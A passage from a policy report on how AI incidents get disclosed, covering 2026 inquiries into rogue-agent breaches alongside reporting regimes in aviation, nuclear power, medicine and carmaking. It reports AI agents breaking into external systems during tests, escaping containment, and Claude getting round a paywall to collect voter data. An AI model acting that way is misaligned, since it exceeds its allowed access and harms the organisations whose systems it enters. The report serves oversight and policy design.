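The omission came to light because regulators shared information. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that the video it had seen ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the car's later movement from another government agency. The department asked Cruise for the rest of the footage and received it on 13 October. Cruise insisted that it had played the whole video at the first meeting. On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying among other things that the company had misrepresented safety information.

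Cruise and General Motors then hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which interviewed 88 people and reviewed more than 200,000 documents. Its January 2024 report suggests how both accounts could be partly true. Staff meant to show regulators the full video and let them draw their own conclusions, but a poor internet connection probably stopped some regulators from seeing all of it. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging, although more than 100 employees knew. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude, and did not find that staff had set out to deceive regulators.

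Cruise paid for that report. In November 2024 it made a more serious admission to prosecutors, that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. It agreed to pay $500,000 under a deferred prosecution agreement, which lets a company avoid trial if it meets certain conditions. It had already agreed to pay $1.5 million to NHTSA for the incomplete reports and $112,500 to California's utilities regulator.

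These penalties total about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company on which General Motors had spent billions. Losing the permits hurt Cruise much more. It stopped driverless operations nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing cost and competition.

The authorities had advantages they would lack with most AI agents. They knew a crash had happened, several had dealt with Cruise, and the company needed their permission to operate. A developer that tests agents on its own servers usually needs no permit, so an authority that catches it omitting information has less leverage over it.

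### The European Commission's requests

The European Commission's AI Office gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some of the requests, to developers the office didn't name, were about security, outside evaluations and monitoring of released models. The Commission can fine a company whose answer is incorrect, incomplete or misleading, and can evaluate a model itself if the answers are insufficient.

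In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed that the office had asked Anthropic and OpenAI about incidents involving their agents. The companies could object that the AI Act excludes models still in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, an Italian news report, quotes an official as saying that the Commission won't apply the rules during a test, but that they do apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. This interpretation would bring many of the 2026 incidents under the Act, but no court has ruled on it.

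The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had already briefed them privately, before going public. The Commission may have learned a good deal since August, but outsiders can't tell because it does not appear to have published those briefings or any answers to its formal requests.

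### Two inquiries in Washington

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, opened an investigation into AI companies in the summer and confirmed it on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. On 14 October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which work like subpoenas. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* cites an Axios source who said the agency wants records of security incidents and safeguards, and some marketing material. The agency also plans to question the companies' top executives.

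The marketing material matters because the FTC can act against deceptive claims. If a company advertised its safeguards as reliable while its engineers knew otherwise, the agency might have a case even if no AI law required the company to report the failure. The agency also intends to send demands to third parties, which could include companies that build tests. But it generally keeps its evidence confidential, and by early December the investigation had added almost nothing to the public record of incidents.

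Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened a separate inquiry into OpenAI on 9 September. In a letter to the company, he asked 16 questions about the Hugging Face breach, requested records of how OpenAI handles rogue agents, and set a deadline of 1 October. His main complaint, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), was that OpenAI had known its agents were misbehaving and let the evaluations continue.

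METR's independent assessment did not examine when OpenAI had learned of the problem. Its three researchers spent six days at the company and concentrated on activity between 7 and 13 July. Hawley also objected that they had been unable to query the internal model behind 95% of the attack activity, and that OpenAI had redacted important details about it. These are good reasons for a second inquiry, since OpenAI had a large influence on what the first one could cover.

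OpenAI responded publicly by pointing to the detailed report it had already published, according to Boston 25 News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach*. A senator's letter can't compel a better answer, and Senator Hawley does not appear to have followed his with a subpoena. Leaked emails provided part of the answer instead, showing that two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring months before the breach.

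Hawley will lose his chairmanship in January 2027, when his party loses control of the Senate, but the subject is likely to stay on the agenda. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats have signalled they will examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. As the majority, they will be able to issue subpoenas.

### The Australian inquiry

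Australia's parliament set up a committee on AI in August 2026, before it knew about the Medicare portal breach. On 6 October the committee questioned OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, in Sydney. Sam Altman, the chief executive, declined to appear, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports.

Kwon agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI hadn't reported it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He said the company had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first, and now thought it better to send a warning with partial information. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* adds that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and so contacted technical counterparts instead of ministers.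 After a more recent hack, OpenAI alerted the New South Wales government within 48 hours.

The company was still reviewing agent tests dating back to November 2025, so its count of affected organisations could rise. It was using its AI models to search about 50 petabytes of data (50 million gigabytes), at a cost of more than $500,000 a day.

Documents brought out more than testimony did. On 23 November the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament after a request from Senator Fatima Payman. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct the delay in Australian time:

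- 19 June: the agent breaks into the portal.
- 12 August: OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date, after a retrospective review.
- 10 September: OpenAI emails a public address at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare.
- 11 September: staff find the message in a daily check of the inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- 15 September: the agency confirms that the portal has a security flaw.
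- 19 September: the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator have heard, nine days after the email.

OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least 29 more to report it. A 72-hour deadline running from discovery would have required the report at least 26 days sooner.

The government's own handling added more than a week to the delay. The messages also show that officials worried OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. A government that learns of an incident privately can have its own reasons to delay disclosure, and in this case the public learned of those reasons only because a senator asked for the records.

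On 10 November the Australian government published 18 recommendations from a separate rapid review by its own agencies, including that it "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". It accepted them all but withheld the review's findings, according to *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) on Bot Mutiny, a small site that cites the Guardian. The same day, the government announced plans for a regulator that would require developers of the most advanced models to report incidents promptly.

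Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) describes a limited safe harbour proposed in the committee's final report. Regulators could not penalise a company using information it was required to give certain authorities about unauthorised activity, but they could still investigate independently and impose penalties based on what they found. None of the committee's 46 recommendations changes the law by itself.

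### The four-business-day rule

Since December 2023, the SEC, the US securities regulator, has required most listed American companies to disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The four days start when the company decides the incident is material. That could be weeks after the company discovers the incident, but it may not delay the decision unreasonably. The attorney general can postpone disclosure that would seriously endanger national security or public safety.

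The rule covers unauthorised events that jeopardise a company's own systems or the information on them. As with data-breach laws, the duty to disclose may therefore fall on the victim of an AI agent rather than the agent's developer. The Hugging Face breach is less clear because the agents also compromised OpenAI's infrastructure.

This rule applies only to companies that file regular reports with the SEC, so it didn't cover OpenAI or Anthropic in the summer of 2026, when both were private. Google and Meta do file these reports, but an intrusion by one of their agents might not be material to companies that large.

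### Anthropic's public offering

A private company that wants to sell shares to the public must first file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, which describes its business and main risks. If the statement contains a material falsehood or omission, investors can sue without proving that the company meant to mislead them. After the offering, the company must file regular reports and follow the four-day rule.

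Companies also take a legal risk if they describe something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2018 Google found a flaw that had exposed private data on its social network, Google+, and did not tell the public. Google's parent company, Alphabet, did not mention the flaw in its next filings. An appeals court ruled in 2021 that investors could pursue a claim over the omission, and Alphabet later agreed to settle for $350 million.

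Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft S-1 on 1 June 2026, before it discovered any of its four intrusions, and published the S-1 on 26 October. The public version described the intrusions. It also disclosed more risks than the draft, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026), which draws on Reuters.

Anthropic had published all four incidents by September, although Hindustan Times calls them previously undisclosed. The more significant news was that the company had delayed training a new base model for more than a month while it improved its protection against theft. Anthropic told investors this because it was selling shares, and no AI incident law would clearly have required the disclosure.

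The S-1 may also have described the cause differently than Anthropic did in July. According to Hindustan Times, it attributed the open internet connection to an error by the outside testing company, whereas Anthropic had earlier blamed a misunderstanding between the two companies. Someone who read only the S-1 might think Anthropic was less at fault.

Risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's IPO filing, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The length is weak evidence of candour, because a company can protect itself from lawsuits by listing every danger it can think of. Jay Ritter, a finance professor quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, says companies going public commonly disclose many risks. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files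 Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic played down the danger of its technology to sound like a normal company.

On 25 October, the day before the filing, Anthropic confirmed to Axios that Claude had got around a paywall in Georgia to collect vote totals for a statistics project. The New Republic's *Claude Spontaneously Accesses Key Swing State’s Voter Data* reports that the company had told state officials and the White House about three weeks earlier, and that federal officials had urged the state to go public, but the state had not done so. The approaching share sale may have encouraged Anthropic to confirm the story, but Axios already had a source, which would explain the timing just as well.

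Securities law is a limited way to learn about AI incidents because its disclosure rules focus on what matters to investors. An intrusion into a small website or a false police tip may not matter much to investors in a company expected to be worth more than $1 trillion.

### Civil discovery

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question its staff under oath before the trial. This process, called discovery, exposes more of a company's files than most regulators see, but it begins only after someone has sued.

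Discovery in a lawsuit against Tesla helped expose a missing crash record. In April 2019 a car using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, ran through a junction in Florida and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing nearby, and badly injured Dillon Angulo. Tesla told the plaintiffs' lawyers that it could not find the car's detailed record of the crash. An expert for the plaintiffs then examined the car's computer and found that the car had sent the record to Tesla within minutes and deleted its own copy.

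Tesla eventually found the record on its servers and said it had made a mistake. The evidence became public at the trial in 2025, where the jury held Tesla partly responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million. Outsiders learned what Tesla's records contained only after six years, and only because the plaintiffs could afford an expert to check the company's answer. The owner of an obscure wiki who has lost only time has little reason to sue, and few lawyers would take the case.

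State governments can bring cases that such victims can't. Besides California's lawsuit, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in mid-October, alleging violations of consumer protection law. If these cases survive early attempts to dismiss them, the states could request transcripts, monitoring alerts and the emails in which employees warned executives.

### Privilege, sealing and settlement

Companies can keep some records out of discovery. Attorney–client privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice, and a related rule protects documents prepared for a lawsuit. A developer that expects to be sued can therefore have its lawyers direct the investigation of an incident and claim that their report is confidential.

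Privilege doesn't protect the underlying facts. If an agent breaks into a server and a lawyer writes a privileged memo about the break-in, a plaintiff can still request the agent's transcript. Courts also reject some privilege claims. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, because the bank would have needed a similar report even without a lawsuit. But such rulings can encourage companies to write less down, which makes it harder for their engineers to learn from incidents. Cruise voluntarily published its law firm's report when it needed to regain regulators' trust.

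Even evidence that a company hands over may never reach the public. Courts often require the parties to keep the documents they exchange confidential, and judges can seal trade secrets and personal details in the court file. Sealing is reasonable for a model's design or an unfixed security flaw, but less so for the date executives learned of an incident.

Most civil cases also end before a trial. In January 2026 Google and the chatbot company Character.AI agreed to settle several lawsuits by families who blamed Character.AI's chatbots for harm to their children, including suicides. Families have good reasons to settle, since a trial is slow, painful and uncertain, but the public may never see the evidence a trial would have produced. State attorneys general are better placed to hold out for that evidence, and could require OpenAI to publish the incident records as a condition of settling.

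## How aviation, nuclear power, medicine and carmaking surface hazards

Lawsuits and official inquiries usually start with an incident that somebody already knows about. Aviation, nuclear power, medicine and carmaking also have routine channels for reporting problems that few people have noticed. In the United States, each industry has several such channels, partly because people will tell a researcher or a colleague things they would not tell someone who can fine them.

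### Aviation

A pilot who drifts off an assigned altitude can report the mistake to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). Air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew use it too. Reporting is voluntary and can cover anything they consider a hazard, even if nothing went wrong. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, pays for the system, but NASA runs it and receives the reports.

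NASA's analysts, many of them former pilots and controllers, read the reports and sometimes phone the sender with questions. They then remove anything that could identify the sender. If a hazard looks urgent, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it. It also publishes a monthly newsletter and adds many of the anonymised reports to a public database.

The FAA is not allowed to use the report as evidence against the person who sent it. If it learns of the mistake some other way, such as from radar, it can still find that a pilot broke a rule. But it will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence if the mistake was inadvertent, they reported it within ten days, and they had a clean record for the previous five years. These protections don't cover accidents or crimes, and NASA passes reports of them to the authorities.

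Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied nine safety-critical American industries and call the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) the gold standard for voluntary reporting. It has received more than two million reports since 1975. They attribute its success partly to NASA, which runs it and which people trust because it doesn't regulate airlines, and partly to the FAA's decision to involve the industry early in the design. But each report is one person's account, and nobody can check it with the sender once analysts have removed the name.

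Accidents go through a separate, mandatory channel. An aircraft's operator must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) of any death, serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft, and of certain dangerous events that hurt nobody, such as a fire in flight. The NTSB can demand evidence but can't fine anyone or write rules. It invites the airline and the manufacturer to contribute technical staff, and Wei and Heim note that companies cooperate partly to get access to the findings. The board then publishes the probable cause and its recommendations. People suing for damages can't use the board's conclusions in court, though they can use the underlying facts.

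### Nuclear power

The operator of an American nuclear plant must phone the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) within one to eight hours of an urgent event. It must also file a written licensee event report within 60 days for a wider range of events. These include an emergency shutdown, running the plant outside the conditions of its licence, and a fault that could have stopped a safety system from working. None of these requires an injury or a release of radiation. The NRC publishes the reports, which must give the cause, similar past events at the plant and the planned repairs.

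Nuclear regulators can require companies to report near misses because each plant's licence specifies what its safety equipment must be able to do. If a backup pump turns out to have been broken for longer than the licence allows, the company must report it, and engineers do not need to debate whether the event was significant.

The company gets no immunity for reporting, although the NRC usually treats minor violations leniently if the company records and fixes them. The NRC also stations its own resident inspectors at every operating plant, normally at least two, who can go anywhere on the site and read the plant's internal log of problems. They must move to another plant after seven years, so that they don't become too close to the people they inspect.

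The nuclear industry also has its own channel, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes staff from other plants. The team watches people work, grades the plant and tells its managers what to improve. The public doesn't see the grades, but the chief executives of other nuclear companies do, and the industry's insurer considers them when setting premiums. INPO also circulates lessons from events at one plant to all the others. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to keep confidential the reports that INPO had voluntarily given it.

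All of these channels failed at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002 workers found that acid had eaten a hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving less than a centimetre of inner lining to hold in the pressurised water. The corrosion had gone on for years. The company later acknowledged that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC about the lid's condition, and agreed to pay $28 million. Reporting rules therefore need penalties for lying, even in an industry with inspectors on site.

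### Medicine

Drug manufacturers must report a side effect to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 15 days of learning of it if it is serious and not already mentioned on the drug's label. They report other side effects periodically. Doctors, pharmacists and patients can report voluntarily through MedWatch. The FDA keeps their names confidential, and filing a report does not count as admitting that the drug caused the harm. FDA staff look for reactions reported more often with one drug than with others, and the public can search the reports in an online database.

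*Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviews 37 studies from 12 countries to measure how much this kind of scheme misses. Each study searched intensively for side effects, for example in patients' records, and compared the total with the number reported to the local or national scheme. In the median study, the scheme had missed 94% of the side effects that the search found, and the middle half of the estimates lay between 82% and 98%.

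Even serious reactions mostly went unreported. In some studies of general practice, a median of 80% of serious reactions went unreported, compared with 95% of all reactions. In hospitals, the median for serious reactions was 95%. These figures describe voluntary reporting, mostly by busy doctors who may not have suspected the drug. They don't measure how often manufacturers break their legal duty to report, and they predate widespread online reporting.

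Medical device manufacturers have a broader duty. They must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, normally within 30 days. They must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and serious injuries to the manufacturer. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that mandatory reports from manufacturers make up 90% of the FDA's central database.

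Hospitals had no such duty in 1986, when the General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, found that fewer than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA. The more serious the problem, the less likely the hospital was to report it. This resembles how listed companies withheld cyberattacks, although the hospitals may have had different reasons for not reporting.

For about two decades, the FDA also let some medical device manufacturers summarise familiar problems instead of reporting each one individually, and it left these summaries out of its public database. Kaiser Health News exposed the scale of this in March 2019. In 2016, for example, the FDA published 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions involving one company's surgical staplers but left out nearly 10,000 others. A surgeon who checked the database would have badly underestimated how often the staplers failed.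 The FDA ended the programme in 2019 and released records of about 5.7 million incidents.

The FDA had a sensible reason to accept summaries, since its staff would have learned little from thousands of nearly identical reports, but it could have published the totals. California's reporting law creates a similar risk for AI, because the public will see only a yearly anonymised summary.

### Cars

Since the early 2000s, larger carmakers have had to send the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) "early warning" data every quarter. They list claims that a vehicle caused a death or injury, and count complaints, warranty repairs and reports of property damage for each part of the car. NHTSA's analysts look for clusters, such as a run of warranty repairs to one model's brakes, that could reveal a defect before anyone crashes. NHTSA publishes the data on deaths and injuries but keeps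 the warranty and complaint counts confidential. Carmakers get no immunity for what they report.

In 2014 Honda admitted that over 11 years it had left 1,729 of 2,873 claims about deaths and injuries, or 60%, out of this data. It blamed data-entry errors, programming errors and an overly narrow reading of the rules, and agreed to pay $70 million in penalties for this and other reporting failures. Wei and Heim describe carmakers exploiting unclear rules more deliberately in NHTSA's defect investigations. The carmakers denied that problems affected safety and gave confusing answers, and one later recalled cars for the same problem it had disputed.

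In 2021, NHTSA issued a standing general order that separately requires companies to report certain crashes if an automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. The order also covers driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake while a human supervises. Companies initially had one day to report the most serious crashes, and since June 2025 they have had five. NHTSA publishes the reports, but companies can ask it to withhold the description of what happened, as Tesla has done. Companies don't have to report a robotaxi that runs a red light without crashing.

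Automated vehicles have one advantage over other AI systems because regulators can compare crashes with the number of miles driven, as Santoro (2026) points out in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*. NHTSA's published counts are not adjusted for mileage, so analysts have to find the mileage elsewhere. If reports of incidents involving other AI systems double in a year, by contrast, the systems may be failing more often, people may be using them more, or detection or reporting may have improved.

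### What each channel catches

| Channel | Does it catch near misses? | How complete is it? |
|---|---|---|
| ASRS | Yes, voluntarily | Unknown |
| FAA wildlife-strike reports | Yes, including strikes that do no damage | About 91% for commercial aircraft |
| NTSB accident notices | Only certain dangerous events | No figure, but an airliner crash is hard to hide |
| Nuclear licensee event reports | Yes, by law | No overall figure |
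| Voluntary drug reports | Mostly only harm | About 6% in the typical study |
| Device reports | Yes, for dangerous malfunctions | Under 1% of hospital problems in 1986, before hospitals had a duty |
| Carmakers' early-warning data | Partly, through repairs and complaints | Honda reported 40% of its death and injury claims |
| NHTSA's standing order | No, only crashes | Unknown |

The wide gap in reporting between wildlife strikes and drug reactions is probably due more to how easy the events are to recognise than to the law. A bird that hits a plane makes a noise and often leaves a stain, whereas a patient's rash has many possible causes, and the doctor has to suspect the drug before reporting the reaction. Wildlife strikes also have more witnesses. According to Wei and Heim, one system supplies most of the FAA's reports, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff supplied 7%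 of the reports and added details to another 7% that others had submitted.

An AI incident is often hard for affected outsiders to recognise, like the rash. Neither the Philadelphia police nor the German wiki's moderators recognised theirs. The developer can recognise an incident more easily, as a pilot can a bird strike, if a monitor is checking each run for internet access. This is a good argument for giving developers the main duty to report, while letting outsiders report what they see.

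Reporting channels that record only harm miss most of the evidence. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm, 18% caused minor harm and 82% caused none. They also cite an estimate that near misses outnumber harmful events by up to 300 to 1. Nobody knows the ratio for AI. Hoefer also argues for collecting near misses because they can show which failures keep almost happening, while an accident shows only one failure.

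### Copying aviation

A close copy of ASRS, the model for many AI proposals, has already failed in the railway industry. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a confidential scheme for reporting close calls and had NASA run it. Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 American railway companies joined, and that some later left because they thought it didn't work. A trusted operator therefore isn't enough if companies see no benefit in taking part.

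Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing than the railways to take part. The developers compete fiercely and already withhold details of their models and training data. Some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes rely on labour unions, which barely exist in AI. AI incidents also span many industries, so far more parties would have to take part. The FAA works closely with the airlines it regulates, and a similar relationship in AI might lead to regulatory capture, where a regulator ends up serving the industry.

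ASRS protects individuals, usually a pilot who made a mistake, knows about it and could lose a licence, whereas in an AI incident the model took the action and the company has the transcript. A similar system for AI could still help an engineer who left an internet connection open, or someone at a testing company who noticed a fault. But they would need an exception to their confidentiality agreements, and protection from their employers as well as from the government.

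AI incident reports would also be harder to anonymize. Removing the airline's name is enough to anonymize a report to NASA about a confusing runway sign, because thousands of pilots have seen that sign. Only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, so a report about a thousand agents in a hacking test would identify the developer to anyone who follows the industry. NASA's approach would work better for hazards, such as a fault in testing software that several developers use, because a report could describe the fault without mentioning the incident.

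### Copying nuclear power

Nuclear power is a closer match to AI in some ways. It has few operators, each with a large technical staff, and the worst possible accident would affect people far away. METR's access to Anthropic's internal systems resembles a resident inspector's, but Anthropic invited METR and can end the arrangement, whereas a nuclear company can't send the NRC's inspectors away. If governments made such access compulsory, they could also copy the NRC's seven-year limit on an inspector's time at one site, to address the worry that embedded researchers will become too sympathetic to the company.

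Peer review would be harder for AI developers to copy. Most nuclear plants sell electricity in separate regional markets, so one operator gains little from another's embarrassment, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers and staff. A developer that sent its engineers into a rival's laboratory would learn valuable secrets, and a report of the rival's incident could help it win a contract. Developers could reduce the risk to secrets by hiring retired staff or outside specialists as reviewers, but some of these reviewers' knowledge would be out of date.

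AI developers share one of the nuclear industry's motives, since an accident at one company can lead to regulation of them all. After the Hugging Face breach, the Federal Trade Commission sent demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. So far, this motive has produced nothing like INPO's grades. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), through which developers share information privately, warns that a single mechanism for information sharing, incident reports and emergency responses may suit none of these purposes.

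The hardest part of the nuclear system to copy is the list of reportable failures, because AI has no agreed equivalent of a broken backup pump. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) points out that AI's abilities change quickly and that experts disagree more about what to measure in AI than about the results of a drug trial or whether an aircraft is fit to fly. It still treats aviation and clinical research as useful examples, since both combine outside review with some sharing of results.

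Developers could partly solve this problem by writing down the limits of each test before it starts, such as which networks and accounts the agent may use and how much it may spend. A breach of those limits would then be reportable, much like a breach of a plant's licence. Developers would be tempted to set vague or generous limits, so a regulator would have to set a minimum standard for them. The rule wouldn't cover behaviour that nobody had thought to forbid, such as sending a form to the police.

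The FDA's rule on device malfunctions offers another trigger that doesn't depend on harm. Applied to AI, it would require a developer to report any event that would be likely to cause serious harm if it happened again. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) explains that AI needs a trigger like this because a developer may see a model help a user towards a biological weapon, or see a thief copy the model, but never see the resulting harm. The paper therefore proposes requiring escalation before any harm occurs if there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the danger and its results. This test is stricter than the FDA's and would leave out most of the incidents of 2026, so it suits an emergency alert better than a routine report.

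### Three designs for AI

Wei and Heim don't propose a single system. They list seven choices that anyone designing one has to make:

- whether the goal is to learn from failures or to hold companies accountable
- who reports, and to whom
- whether the system covers safety, security or rights
- whether it takes hazards and near misses or only harm
- whether reporting is voluntary or mandatory
- who can find out the reporter's identity
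- what the recipient does with the report

The choice of goal affects most of the other choices. A system for learning depends on people admitting mistakes, while one for accountability must be able to use those admissions. Wei and Heim found that a single system rarely does both, so a government that wants both probably needs separate channels. Aviation, for example, has ASRS alongside mandatory reporting.

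They also recommend collecting reports from many kinds of people. In a European poll they cite, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product reported it to the shop or service provider, 26% to the manufacturer and only 10% to a government agency. Someone harmed by an AI agent will probably also complain to the company whose app they were using. That company needs a way to pass the complaint on to the model's developer, who may be the only one able to find the cause. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center is an example of how to simplify reporting for the public. It takes reports of everything from oil spills to railway accidents and forwards them to the right agency.

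For serious incidents, Wei and Heim suggest a quick initial report that the company can correct later. The European Commission's reporting form already works roughly this way. According to Sidhu and colleagues, companies first report what went wrong and the likely cause, then give the definitive cause in the final report. Anthropic's changing account of its own intrusions suggests that a company may not be able to identify even a likely cause in the first week.

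Some evidence suggests that mandatory reporting can also reduce harm. In a 2023 study cited by Wei and Heim, Kesari found that complaints about identity theft fell by 10.1% on average in states that made companies report data breaches to the state attorney general. Some of these laws exempted encrypted data, and companies used the exemption to avoid reporting breaches in which the thief had also stolen the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. Companies may have improved their security because they expected to have to report breaches. However, consumers' complaints are an indirect measure of harm.

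In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) propose requiring companies to report certain incidents, letting other organisations and individuals report voluntarily, and giving the public and journalists their own channel. One federal body would set minimum standards that other agencies could adapt to their industries, and an independent board would investigate the most significant incidents, as the NTSB does. Dixon and Frase argue for combining the channels because each misses something. Healthcare's reliance on voluntary reports, for example, left incidents out and produced data that nobody could compare.

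Moderators of the German wiki could have used the public channel to report the strange pages in June without knowing who was responsible. An agency that received similar complaints from several websites might have connected them months before the researchers did. The proposal fits Anthropic's intrusions less well. Dixon and Frase describe an incident as an event in which someone suffers harm, and they wrote in March 2024, when most known cases involved products in public use. A reporting duty based on their definition could exclude near misses and tests that escaped containment without doing damage.

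*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara of the AI governance think tank GovAI, addresses those gaps. It came out on 18 September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face breach. Kara notes that California officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report, which the wording of the law had left unclear. OpenAI notified the European authorities, but EU rules do not require an outside investigation or the sharing of lessons with other developers.

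The brief recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. Independent investigators would examine the serious ones. Developers would have to preserve specified data, make their agents easier to trace, and plan repairs that somebody checks. Lessons would go to the rest of the industry. The brief also recommends piloting safe harbours to encourage early, candid reports.

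These changes would have made most of the known incidents of 2026 reportable. Better tracing would also have helped Hugging Face identify its intruder. But none of the seven headline recommendations requires developers to search their records, although a duty to preserve data would at least make a later search possible.

All three designs work best when a few identifiable companies hold the evidence. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, warn that such companies are only part of the problem. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that AI models anyone can download could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. People have also downloaded large numbers of tools for building agents, about half of them designed to work without tight restrictions. The developer of a downloaded model usually has no transcript of what it does on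 someone else's computer. For these systems, reports from victims and the public matter more, and drug safety is a closer comparison than nuclear power.

### Candour and accountability

Supporters of safe harbours argue that the details most useful for preventing the next incident are also useful in court, so companies have a reason to leave them out of their reports. *Beyond Training* (2026) draws on this argument from aviation and recommends separating reports from liability and keeping operators, regulators and investigators apart. Without that separation, it warns, companies tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them.

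The White House's task force is moving toward combining incident reporting with enforcement, since Emil Michael, the official designing its reporting process, also threatened developers with export controls. A company might reasonably hesitate to send him the details of an ambiguous near miss. Congress could instead assign the reports to an agency with no power to punish and leave enforcement to another body.

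In the disclosure model with a fixed cost, firms stay silent if their value is below twice that cost. If a safe harbour cut the cost from 0.1 to 0.05, the threshold would fall from 0.2 to 0.1, and half of the firms that had stayed silent would disclose. But most safe harbours exclude the worst incidents, so firms will have to be pushed into disclosing those by legal duties and penalties.

Critics can reply that a safe harbour rewards misconduct. A company might cut corners to release a model on time, report the resulting break-in and then claim protection. It might also report only after a journalist calls. Confidentiality makes this worse, because customers and victims can't judge whether the regulator was too lenient, and regulators sometimes withhold information the public needs, as the hidden stapler reports show. ASRS is also an imperfect comparison, because a pilot who makes a dangerous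 mistake is on board the aircraft, while an AI company's executives can expose strangers to risks they don't share.

These objections apply more to blanket immunity than to a narrow safe harbour like the one in ASRS. An AI version could copy its conditions by covering only inadvertent failures that the developer reported within a few days of discovery and that seriously harmed nobody outside the company. A developer would not qualify if it left out important facts or if its executives had ignored warnings, as two OpenAI employees say theirs did. Victims would still receive a notice and could still sue.

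A safe harbour for AI incidents, adapted from aviation's, should cover only what the company writes for the report. The FAA can give up using a pilot's report because it may have radar data, recordings or other witnesses. In an AI incident the developer often holds nearly all the evidence, so a rule that also protected the transcripts could make it impossible to hold anyone responsible. The developer should have to preserve the transcripts, alerts and emails that existed before the report, and these should stay available to courts and investigators.

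Confidentiality can also be narrow. NASA publishes the mistake but conceals who made it. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a paper led by Noam Kolt of the University of Toronto, proposes that developers report safety information to government, industry and civil society. These groups need different details. A victim needs to know which systems an agent entered, a rival developer which setting was wrong, and perhaps only the regulator needs the full record. The public needs to know at least how many incidents there were and how serious they were, to avoid repeating the FDA's mistake with the staplers.

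Nuclear law suggests a way to encourage candour without granting immunity. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes how researchers have looked to rules that make a plant's operator liable for an accident, cap that liability and require insurance. Under strict liability, victims would not need to prove carelessness, so a developer would have less to lose by admitting it in a report. Insurers would also want to know about near misses before setting a premium. However, a low cap could leave the victims of a disaster uncompensated.

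Nobody has tested whether any of these protections would make AI developers report more, so GovAI's suggestion of a pilot is sensible. For two years, a regulator could offer protection for reported near misses and have independent investigators search a sample of each developer's transcripts. If the investigators kept finding near misses that the developer knew about but had not reported, the protection wouldn't be working.

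## What outside shocks do to reporting

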